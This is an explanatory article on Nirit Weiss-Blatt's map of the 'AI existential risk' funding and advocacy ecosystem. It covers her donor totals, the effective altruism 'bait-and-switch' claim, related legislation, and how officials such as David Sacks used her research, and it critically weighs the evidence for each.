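# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem

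## What the map shows and who made it

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem lists organizations, funders and people who work on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. It accompanies a longer text, "The Ultimate Guide to 'AI Existential Risk' Ecosystem", which Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote for her newsletter, AI Panic. In her articles, she uses "ecosystem" broadly to include research institutes, campaign groups and YouTube channels, as well as the donors who fund many of them.

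Weiss-Blatt wants readers, especially journalists, to see that many warnings of extinction come from people who know one another and share the same backers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asked reporters covering any story about AI getting out of control to consider who is giving the warning, what framework of ideas shaped it, and who funds the work. Her guide and map in effect answer those questions.

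### Weiss-Blatt's earlier work

Weiss-Blatt was once a research fellow at the University of Southern California's communication and journalism school, Annenberg, according to her Freethink biography. Her book, *The TECHLASH and Tech Crisis Communication*, is about the "techlash", the turn of press and public opinion against the big technology companies. She contributes to Techdirt, a technology policy blog, and has written for Newsweek, The Daily Beast and Tech Policy Press.

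Weiss-Blatt specializes in how the press covers technology, and she came to write about the AI safety community through that work. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Weiss-Blatt (2023) announced on her personal blog a guide to ten ways the media frame generative AI, ordered from most favorable to most hostile. By mid-April she was writing about the people journalists quoted. *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt, distinguished executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in her view used apocalyptic talk to market real products, from those for whom "AI panic is their product". Her main example of the second group was the institutes of the effective altruism movement. Later that month she criticized "The AI Dilemma", a presentation by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, and in May she listed seven flaws in AI coverage.

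Nearly eight months before she announced the guide, Weiss-Blatt had already said in print that people made a living from AI panic, so she went through the funding records with a suspicion to confirm. That does not make the records wrong, but a critic with a settled view chose what to list and what to call it.

She set out that view most carefully in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), a primer written with two policy analysts, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. The three use "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue levelheadedly, but they object to fear appeals and inflated threats, which they think push lawmakers toward rules that would stifle useful inventions. They say the signs of a technopanic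 include quasi-religious language about godlike machines, constant allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping state control that ignore the drawbacks.

Reletter's newsletter directory lists 27 issues of *AI Panic* as of mid-2026, all of them free. Weiss-Blatt has said that she is also writing a book on the subject.

### Existential risk, effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

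An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently or drastically curtail its potential. AI is one possible cause, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *existential risk* also names asteroids, supervolcanoes and accidents with synthetic biology. Weiss-Blatt mostly uses the term to mean extinction, and her guide covers only the risk from AI.

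Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It took its present form in February 2012, when Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism. The public came to know it through charities that hand out malaria nets, but it has also made AI risk one of its main causes. Weiss-Blatt treats EA as the twin of the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with it and grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

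She also argues, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, that effective altruism's leaders cared most about existential risk from the beginning and kept it out of their public material to avoid frightening off recruits. This contradicts the usual history, in which the movement began with global poverty and drifted toward AI. Her evidence is posts from the movement's own forums and a dissertation by the researcher Mollie Gleiberman. Some of the posts are blunt, such as Yudkowsky's 2013 statement that the other parts of EA mattered only insofar as they raised visibility and drew more people into "the actual plot". Others can be read more mildly. MacAskill observed in 2012 that newcomers tend to start with poverty or animal suffering, then hear the arguments about existential risk and often find them convincing. That does not necessarily mean they were tricked, though several members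 quoted in the same article did complain of a bait-and-switch.

Open Philanthropy's grants connect the movement to the organizations on the map. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to Weiss-Blatt, it made AI safety a priority area in 2016. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

### When the guide appeared

Weiss-Blatt published the guide between December 5, 2023, and April 29, 2024. On the first date, she announced it in an article as the next instalment. By the second, she was citing it by title in Techdirt as the place where readers could find the "broader landscape" behind the lobbying campaigns she had just described. Warnings of extinction had reached the front pages in 2023, and governments in Washington, London and Brussels were still working out their response when the guide appeared.

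### From donor to organization to activity

In a review of 2023 that Techdirt published that December, Weiss-Blatt described how she traced the money. She used public data from effective altruist organizations' websites, a portal called OpenBook, and a list of donations that Vipul Naik maintains. The main funders she identified were Open Philanthropy; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances; the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX; and the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist grantmaker. She excluded funding for what she called near-term concerns, including privacy, fairness, disinformation and the effects of AI on jobs. Her count would therefore exclude a research group that studies biased hiring software, even if the group criticized the AI industry.

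Weiss-Blatt connects the Center for AI Safety's funding to its public campaigning and its work on legislation. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the center, and Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of its funds. In 2023 the center issued an open letter that placed the danger from AI alongside that of pandemics and nuclear war, and The New York Times reported it under a headline about the "Risk of Extinction". The center also proposed a ban on open-source models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already exceeded. Hendrycks worked with the California state senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

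Some steps in this chain are better supported than others. Grant records can establish the payment, and the center put its own name to the letter. But these facts don't show whether Open Philanthropy asked for the letter, or whether Hendrycks would have thought differently with another donor. A line between two names on a chart looks the same whether a funder pays people to hold a view or finds people who already hold it and pays them to work on it full time.

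The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify because it both receives money and gives it away. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark founded it with three others, and in March 2023 it published the open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their largest systems for at least six months. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that many of the signatories did not believe in an existential risk and signed to draw attention to other dangers, so a signature alone is weak evidence that someone belongs to the network. Weiss-Blatt (2026) pointed out in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the institute gave $500,000 to Harris's Center for Humane Technology for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with x-risk. Harris then became a leading voice in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached theaters in March 2026 and closes with his call to action.

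In her 2023 review, Weiss-Blatt attributed nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds to Elon Musk. She corrected this a year later, reporting that the institute had converted a gift of cryptocurrency into $665 million, which made it a $674 million organization. On those figures, Musk's share can only be small. A diagram based on her first account would have wrongly shown him as the largest funder.

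Some of the recipients are not lobbying groups. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and about $4.3 million to Rational Animations, which both make animated YouTube videos. Weiss-Blatt counts both among the channels that carry prophecies of AI doom to children. She also wrote about Stop AI as part of the ecosystem, though she described it as poor, informal and without the donors on whom the rest often relies. Stop AI is a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area with four full-time members and perhaps fifteen part-time volunteers, and its activists have blockaded OpenAI's doors. The groups in her category therefore share the belief that AI may end humanity, and they usually, but not always, have funding from such donors.

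### The AI safety community's own map

People on Weiss-Blatt's map made their own, the Map of AI Existential Safety, either before hers or at about the same time. It went online in 2023. Its makers announced it in *The URL is aisafety.world* as a "reasonably comprehensive list" of organizations, people and resources. It included research organizations, blogs and forums, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career support and funders. Visitors could hover over an item for a short description or click through to its website. The entries came from a spreadsheet where anyone could leave a correction. A contributor known as plex started the project, and an organization called Nonlinear paid for it through a bounty.

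A new version followed on April 15, 2025. Robertson (2025), in *Map of AI Safety v2*, announced that it was live at AISafety.com and that the first had become a popular reference tool within the community. The new map sorts its entries into 16 categories, each with its own area on the drawing:

- advocacy, governance and strategy
- conceptual research, empirical research, capabilities research and forecasting
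- funding, research support and career support
- training and education
- blogs, newsletters, podcasts, videos and other resources

The grouping into five lines is only for ease of reading; the map shows all 16 separately. Discontinued projects go in a "graveyard", and a searchable list below the drawing repeats the map's data. Each entry has little more than a name, a sentence about the work and a category. PauseAI, for example, is listed under advocacy as a group that campaigns for governments to pause AI development.

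This map groups organizations by the work they do, not by who funds them, so neighboring entries may have no other connection. The community made it to help newcomers find a course, a job or a cause to support, and one reader reported making a small donation after finding the site's advice for donors. Weiss-Blatt, using the same kind of information, treats the number of groups as evidence of an organized campaign and considers each group's donors and demands the important facts about it.

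Weiss-Blatt has used the community's map at least once. In a comment under *Map of AI Safety v2*, a reader noted that the map had appeared the day before in "The Doomers' Dilemma", a post on AI Panic, and joked that its author seemed to be "quite a fan of the map". The comment is only about that post and does not establish who drew the map that goes with the guide. The guide was already out almost a year before version 2 was published.

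Weiss-Blatt's map borrows from a public directory that the field's own members keep and invite additions to, so it is hard to dismiss the field's size as a critic's invention. By December 2024 she was writing of "hundreds of organizations", sustained by $1.6 billion from the effective altruism movement.

But a directory of this kind is a poor basis for saying what all those organizations want. Fortune (2025) described Weiss-Blatt as documenting hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or even moratoriums on advanced AI, in a report that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had cited her research. The community's categories do not fit that description well. Advocacy and governance are two of the 16, and the others can include a podcast, a reading course or a laboratory that tests language models and has never lobbied a legislature.

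## The argument that a few donors built the movement

Weiss-Blatt believes that a few rich donors funded most of the organizations on her map. In December 2024, she wrote that a "follow the money" investigation had revealed a top-down movement, meaning that donors created it rather than that it grew out of public concern. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Fortune also names a fourth donor from her research, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

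She argues that these donors paid for institutes, research grants and recruitment, and that their money turned a fringe belief into a prominent one. The groups they supported then gained influence over the press and legislation.

### From grants to headlines and Congress

Her most detailed example of a funded claim reaching the public comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project's funders included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and MIRI handled its donations as its fiscal sponsor. In "The AI Dilemma", Harris said that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. The New York Times and Time printed the statistic in opinion articles. AI Impacts contacted people who attended two machine learning conferences, and 17 percent responded. Weiss-Blatt checked the survey's anonymized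 data and found that only 162 of the 738 respondents answered the question about humans failing to control AI. Half of them, 81 people, put the probability at 10 percent or higher.

Her complaint about the small sample is weaker than it looks, because by her own account AI Impacts asked only some of the respondents the extinction questions, and a subset can still represent the whole sample. The 17 percent response rate is a bigger problem, since researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. "Half of AI researchers" was still an exaggeration, and organizations with a stake in the answer had paid for the survey.

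Some of the same donors pay for journalism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian and pays their salaries. Its donors include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The donors also pay for people in government. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes staff funded by Open Philanthropy in the congressional offices most involved in AI rules, including all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had chosen to look into the technology. Some of the money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told Politico that this network was skewing the debate, and one attributed the effect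 to repetition. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes reporting that Open Philanthropy also gave tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks, including RAND and Georgetown University's CSET.

People who hand out the money have themselves claimed a good deal of influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has helped allocate grants for two of the funders on Weiss-Blatt's list, wrote in November 2024 that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Weiss-Blatt quoted the remark in her Freethink article on the media's blind spot. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including export controls on chips and the draft code of practice for the EU AI Act, to dozens of people working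 for years, mostly behind the scenes. Both men have reason to think well of their own side's work, and Habryka was describing the spread of ideas through a website, which cost far less than the grants.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a similar history. For a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, creating a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campaigners turned to social video only later. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap with the public", and the group sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. This late effort to reach the public suggests that the movement did not start there.

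### Which came first, the movement or the money

The fullest academic account of this funding, Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, supports much of what Weiss-Blatt says. They write that it is "difficult to overstate the importance" of Open Philanthropy's money, which paid for young researchers' training, supported academic work and made new organizations possible. They think it also let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. They call the movement an elite-led project and compare it with the nuclear safety community, whereas climate change and animal welfare became public causes early on.

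The chronology fits Weiss-Blatt's thesis less well. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also in 2005. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, and Open Philanthropy's AI program from 2016. Early funding came from a small group of private donors, and the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's main one. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and joined other wealthy backers in founding OpenAI, and these sums were far larger than any before them. The donors on Weiss-Blatt's list greatly expanded a small field whose central belief and first institutes came from other people.

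Funders were already expanding the AI safety field quickly before ChatGPT was released and the public took an interest. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grants from within the community, cites estimates of about $9 million in total spending on AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruism alone in 2019.

Campos and Schiff attribute the 2023 surge in media attention largely to the release of ChatGPT and similar systems, and to events such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, resigning from Google. They add that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its AI policy grants after the surge. Some of the money Weiss-Blatt treats as a cause of the panic was therefore a response to it.

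### The EU AI Act and SB 1047

Weiss-Blatt says the movement's demands had become more authoritarian by 2024. The Center for AI Policy wanted a strict licensing regime with civil and criminal liability for developers, and a proposal called "A Narrow Path" called for a 20-year pause. She presents two laws as warnings of what happens when governments listen to the movement.

In her account, Tegmark successfully pushed the European Union to include general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind ChatGPT, in its AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023. Gabriele Mazzini, its lead author, later said that the regulatory bar "maybe has been set too high". Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, reported in September 2024 that regulatory barriers were especially burdensome for young technology companies. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora without making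 it available in Europe, Altman blamed the need to comply with regulation.

These complaints are about cost and legal uncertainty, and none mentions extinction. Weiss-Blatt concedes in an endnote that Altman probably had a mixture of laws in mind, including older rules on data protection. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, so Tegmark's lobbying can explain at most the part on general-purpose systems. She documents people's later regret about the act but doesn't show that fear of extinction produced the rules they regretted.

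California's SB 1047 has a clearer link to the network, since the Center for AI Safety worked on it and other groups with effective altruist funding supported it. The bill included strict liability for developers. Academics and startup founders, whom Weiss-Blatt describes as caught off guard, formed a coalition against it before Newsom vetoed it. She fits both measures to one pattern, in which frightening warnings win support for strict rules and the people who listened later regret it. But SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody had to live with its rules. The network had real influence, since it helped write the bill and get it to the governor's desk, but it couldn't prevent the veto.

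The timing of the center's funding also complicates the argument. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy, the center's main funder, recommended an "exit grant" of about $1.9 million, enough for roughly one more year of operations. It had therefore decided to withdraw before California's lawmakers took up the bill in 2024, though its money still covered the center's costs for most of the debate.

### From $500 million to $1.6 billion

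Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the money behind the network more than tripled in a year. Part of the explanation is that two summaries of public grant data, one of $500 million and the other of $883 million, left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. She noted the omission in a post on X, which survives in a public collection of bookmarks called *Test Information Space*.

| Total | What it includes |
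|---|---|
| $500 million (December 2023) | Grants since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, with three smaller funders |
| $883 million | Another summary of public grant data |
| About $1.1 billion | The $500 million plus the institute's $665 million |
| About $1.5 billion | The $883 million plus the institute's $665 million |
| $1.6 billion (December 2024) | The institute's $665 million and a higher figure for Open Philanthropy |

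The first of the combined totals is $1.165 billion, which she rounded down. She doesn't show the sum behind the $1.6 billion, but she writes in an endnote that it includes the institute's windfall, and that Open Philanthropy's contribution was about $780 million in a new chart, up $45 million from the $735 million in her previous calculation. Adding $883 million, $665 million and $45 million gives $1.593 billion, which rounds to her figure. This is a reconstruction, but the close match makes it likely. If it is right, and if the $883 million included the $735 million, all the other funders together had given about $148 million.

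### What the totals count

The $665 million needs the most care because it makes up about 42 percent of the final total and differs from the rest, which is mostly grants that funders awarded to organizations. It was a gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency, that Buterin gave to a single institute in 2021. The institute may spend the money on campaigns in ten years' time, or on work on something other than AI. If it passes some of the money on, as it did with the $500,000 for Harris's center, adding up both the gift and the later grants counts those dollars twice.

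*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* mentions the gift but leaves it out of its chart. Weiss-Blatt has good reason to object when the gift goes unmentioned, since an organization with that much money can do a great deal. The institute, for example, aims to help start three to five organizations a year through a new foundation. Her figures would be clearest as two numbers, roughly $930 million in grants and $665 million that one institute received. She also stretched the label when she called the whole sum money "from the Effective Altruism movement", because that sum includes one man's cryptocurrency windfall.

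The FTX money is also uncertain because the company went bankrupt in November 2022 and many recipients had to return their grants. The overview estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, with the caveat that this may be too high if some grants never arrived. At least one grant it lists, $250,000 for the AI Impacts survey, was never paid because of the bankruptcy, according to a statement by AI Impacts that Weiss-Blatt reported in 2023. Even the full $32 million would be only 2 percent of $1.6 billion, so on these numbers Bankman-Fried was one of the smallest donors Weiss-Blatt names.

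Double counting among the funders makes little difference. About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money comes from Open Philanthropy, so adding up both funders' grants would count that money twice. But the fund had spent only about $10 million on AI safety in total, so the error could hardly exceed $5 million.

The definition of AI work matters far more. Weiss-Blatt's $780 million combines three of Open Philanthropy's labels: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". She describes all three as different names for funding effective altruist AI safety groups, which is too sweeping, because "Global Catastrophic Risks" also covers pandemic preparedness and forecasting on the funder's website. But excluding the broader labels would miss some AI field-building. For example, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* page lists a $1.8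 million grant for AI events and outreach under capacity building.

Narrower counts are less than half her figure. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for the field at $330 million by 2023, and the overview puts them at $336 million. Adding the overview's figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($53 million), the Future Fund ($32 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($10 million) brings the total for the four funders to about $430 million. Two cryptocurrency donations that the overview lists separately, to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, raise it to about $470 million. These totals support her original figure of half a billion dollars. Most of the later increase comes from the Shiba Inu gift and from wider definitions.

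All these sums also can't show what share of the field the donors paid for, only how much they gave. The overview set out to measure mainly effective altruist funds, and her 2023 total used nearly the same wording to define what it counted. There were also other sources of money. The overview estimates that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, and the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in 2023.

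Recent giving has made the argument over the historical total less important. Coefficient Giving's two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks made about $400 million in public grants in 2025, more than Open Philanthropy had spent on AI through 2023. Coefficient Giving still considers the field underfunded and compares it with climate philanthropy, which received $9 to 15 billion in 2023. The money still comes from a few sources, but those sources are changing. TNW, a technology news site, observed that new funding comes from the founders, employees and budgets of the same handful of AI companies.

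### The bait-and-switch claim

Some of the anger about these sums comes from what effective altruism was supposed to be for. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer, calculated in 2023 that half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives through malaria prevention, at $5,000 each. Weiss-Blatt accuses the founders of a bait-and-switch, which is more serious than changing priorities. She says they planned "from day one" to mislead donors and recruits.

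The earliest of the forum posts she quotes in Techdirt is also the most damaging. In 2011, before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed, someone with the username utilitymonster discussed the careers group that became 80,000 Hours with a high-school student. Weiss-Blatt identifies this person as an influential figure in Giving What We Can, a group for people who pledge part of their income to charity. Utilitymonster advised the group to talk about "lives saved" in public and to "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Others gave similar advice in the following years:

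- MacAskill wrote in November 2012 that, for anyone who took the arguments seriously, relieving global poverty was "dwarfed" by reducing existential risk. He added in the same message that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do.
- Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that "xrisk cannot be the public face of EA", because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognizable as good.
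- The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI risk charities, agreed that year that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".
- Jonas Vollmer, asked in 2018 about a fundraising group he worked with, said that it gave priority to the long-term future but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was pleased to find that the core members put the far future first. But he was uneasy that the public material mentioned it so little, and compared the arrangement, "with some exaggeration", to a conspiracy or a church.

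Mollie Gleiberman's dissertation offers a theory to explain these remarks. She distinguishes a "public-facing" effective altruism, which gives to the world's poorest people, from a "core" whose agenda came from transhumanism, the project of using technology to take humanity beyond its present limits. Both use phrases like "doing good", which newcomers take to mean fighting poverty and insiders use to mean preventing extinction by AI. Gleiberman calls this "strategic ambiguity" and argues that it leads recruits by small steps from an uncontroversial cause to a radical one. The Centre for Effective Altruism did describe its outreach as a funnel, with six levels from "audience" to "leadership". In 2018 it said that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone to the next stage.

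The best reply is that people changed their minds openly. Weiss-Blatt says the tactics were planned "in plain sight", on forums anyone could read, and 80,000 Hours publicly named AI the world's most pressing problem in 2016. A Vox podcast she quotes in Freethink describes rationalists pitching AI to effective altruists they knew, which would have been unnecessary if the movement had existed for that purpose from the start. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), a critical article, likewise describes a philosophy that "has adopted a focus on the long term". The movement's 2017 survey found that newcomers typically started with poverty and branched out later, a pattern that either a funnel or honest persuasion would produce.

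Defenders can also cite how the money was spent. According to the overview, about 12 percent of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away went to AI safety and, by its estimate, only about a tenth of donations by Giving What We Can members went to charities focused on the long-term future. Gleiberman could answer that those members belong to the movement's public-facing side. That answer is harder to apply to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, which spent heavily on global health and farm animal welfare.

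The quotations show that several influential people wanted AI kept in the background and that some members felt deceived, but they fall well short of showing that the founders planned this. Yudkowsky ran MIRI, not the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his colleague Rob Bensinger doubted in 2016 that malaria nets were the right public face for the movement. A 2019 guide for members, which Weiss-Blatt also cites, told them to mention a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel tricked. Its writers knew this complaint was common enough to need an answer.

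## How critics and officials have used the map

The most prominent use of Weiss-Blatt's research came in November 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks argued on X that Americans had not come to distrust AI on their own. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations funded by effective altruist billionaires, and he cited Weiss-Blatt's work on that network. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported the post and collected replies to it.

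### What Sacks added to the research

Weiss-Blatt documents organizations and their donors. Sacks used this work to explain public opinion, which grant records don't measure. He said Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI and had changed the American debate.

Weiss-Blatt partly agrees with Sacks, since she argues that the donors brought a fringe belief into the press and into legislation. But a belief can reach newspapers and Senate offices without persuading many voters. This distinction matters because an official who thinks donors created the public's distrust has a reason to ignore voters who ask for regulation, and Sacks had long wanted the government to leave the industry alone.

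His evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the gap could have causes other than philanthropists' grants. The two countries have different press rules and different recent experiences of economic growth, and people in China may be more careful about what they tell a pollster. A better test would be to track American opinion as the grants grew, or to compare the United States with countries that have a similar press but few such donors.

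The poll also asked about harm in general. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI and people who expect AI to kill everyone can both answer that the harms outweigh the benefits. The donors on Weiss-Blatt's map mainly funded work on extinction risk, so if they had turned Americans against AI, extinction should rank high among Americans' fears.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about "cheating, bias, job loss", and that most of their fears are not the ones the billionaires talk about. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, supports him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that Seismic found the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, below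 job losses and the effect on human relationships.

### The study of what moves people to act

Weiss-Blatt herself publicized some of the best evidence against Sacks's explanation. In spring 2026 she wrote a post about a new study, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* Reletter lists the post under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". In her summary, she wrote that campaigners had pushed stories of human extinction for years without success and were now changing their message.

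Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran the study as a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. It registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. On a relative index, environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. The researchers also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

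*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) found a similar result in a separate test of messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children mobilized people most, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives. They want the public to press for AI rules, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

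Neither test establishes what caused American distrust. Both measured whether a message gets people to act, but a person can come to dislike AI after reading about extinction without signing a petition. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes an experiment with more than 10,000 participants in which accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned, but job loss, bias and disinformation still worried them more. The donors' warnings may therefore have added to public distrust, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for it.

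Sacks's argument also fits badly with Weiss-Blatt's description of the movement as top-down. She says the public never took up the movement's central fear. If she is right, that fear can hardly explain why most Americans in the poll did not see more benefit than harm in AI.

### From extinction to jobs and data centers

Critics drew a new argument from the same study. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thanked the AI Panic blog for pointing out the study. Ng (2026) wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that an "anti-AI coalition" was surveying people to find whatever would turn them against AI, and he predicted a flood of messages about warfare and the environment. He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, but he objected to campaigners who choose their concerns by how well they test and to large AI companies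 that talk about danger to block free, open-source competitors. In the same letter, he backed a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

If Ng is right, Adelstein's reply is weaker. People may fear job losses more than extinction, but the groups most worried about extinction could start funding campaigns about jobs. Some campaigners have planned for this openly. A proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, described a "mobilization gap" between people's passive concern about AI and their willingness to act. The project would test messages about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and record whether people signed a petition or joined a campaign.

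Weiss-Blatt had already complained about message testing in two long articles called "The AI Panic Campaign". *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, an issue of the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, repeated her claim that safety groups were tailoring their messages to manipulate public opinion and win severe legal restrictions. The newsletter warned readers that its summary followed her point of view. Testing messages is common in politics and advertising, and the results don't show whether a message is true. Ng himself called AI-enabled warfare alarming and said that job losses and children's welfare deserved serious attention.

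### Paid creators and journalism fellowships

Both donors and recipients on Weiss-Blatt's funding chart have recently begun to pay for media meant to persuade the public. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media program it started in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced video creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of their output during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make drew 1.6 million.

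This organized work with creators and influencers is much closer to the publicity campaign Sacks described than grants to research institutes are. In spring 2026 Weiss-Blatt criticized academic studies of AI coverage for overlooking it. But most of it began shortly before Sacks's post or after it, so it can explain little of the distrust he was writing about. Creators who take the money also don't necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

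The journalism fellowships started earlier. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, reviewed articles by the Tarbell Center's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The fellows also wrote about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, bias, cheating and data centers' energy use. Most of these are near-term concerns, which Weiss-Blatt left out of her funding count. So the donors who worry about extinction also pay the salaries of some reporters who cover the harms the public fears more, which makes Adelstein's distinction less clear.

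The program is small, however, with seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. They worked in newsrooms that check their stories like any others. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the center and its donors had no control over what fellows wrote. When a fellow at NBC News covered a dispute between OpenAI and groups including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helped fund the center. The Examiner also noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives editors a reason to run such stories regardless of who pays the reporter.

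### Think tanks and commentators

Politico reported on some of the same funding before Weiss-Blatt published her guide. Its 2023 coverage of Open Philanthropy's fellows in congressional offices independently supports her claim that the donors gained influence in Washington, specifically access to lawmakers, but doesn't address public opinion.

The following May, the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation of new technology, published the primer on "technopanic" that Weiss-Blatt wrote with Thierer and Barkley. It turned her criticism of the press into advice for policymakers. Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues collected statements they considered extreme, including Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

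The primer's history of the panic attributes less of it to the donors than Sacks did. It places the turning point in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer said it became one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. News organizations then competed to publish increasingly outlandish claims, peaking in June with a Time cover about "the end of humanity". News organizations seeking readers could have produced all of this coverage without donor funding.

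Some of the primer's examples come from outside the AI safety community. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, wanted an indefinite ban on AI partly to protect people's economic security. Peggy Noonan, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, asked for a pause of a few years. Their essays suggest that people were hostile to AI in 2023 for several reasons, including worries about work that have little to do with effective altruism.

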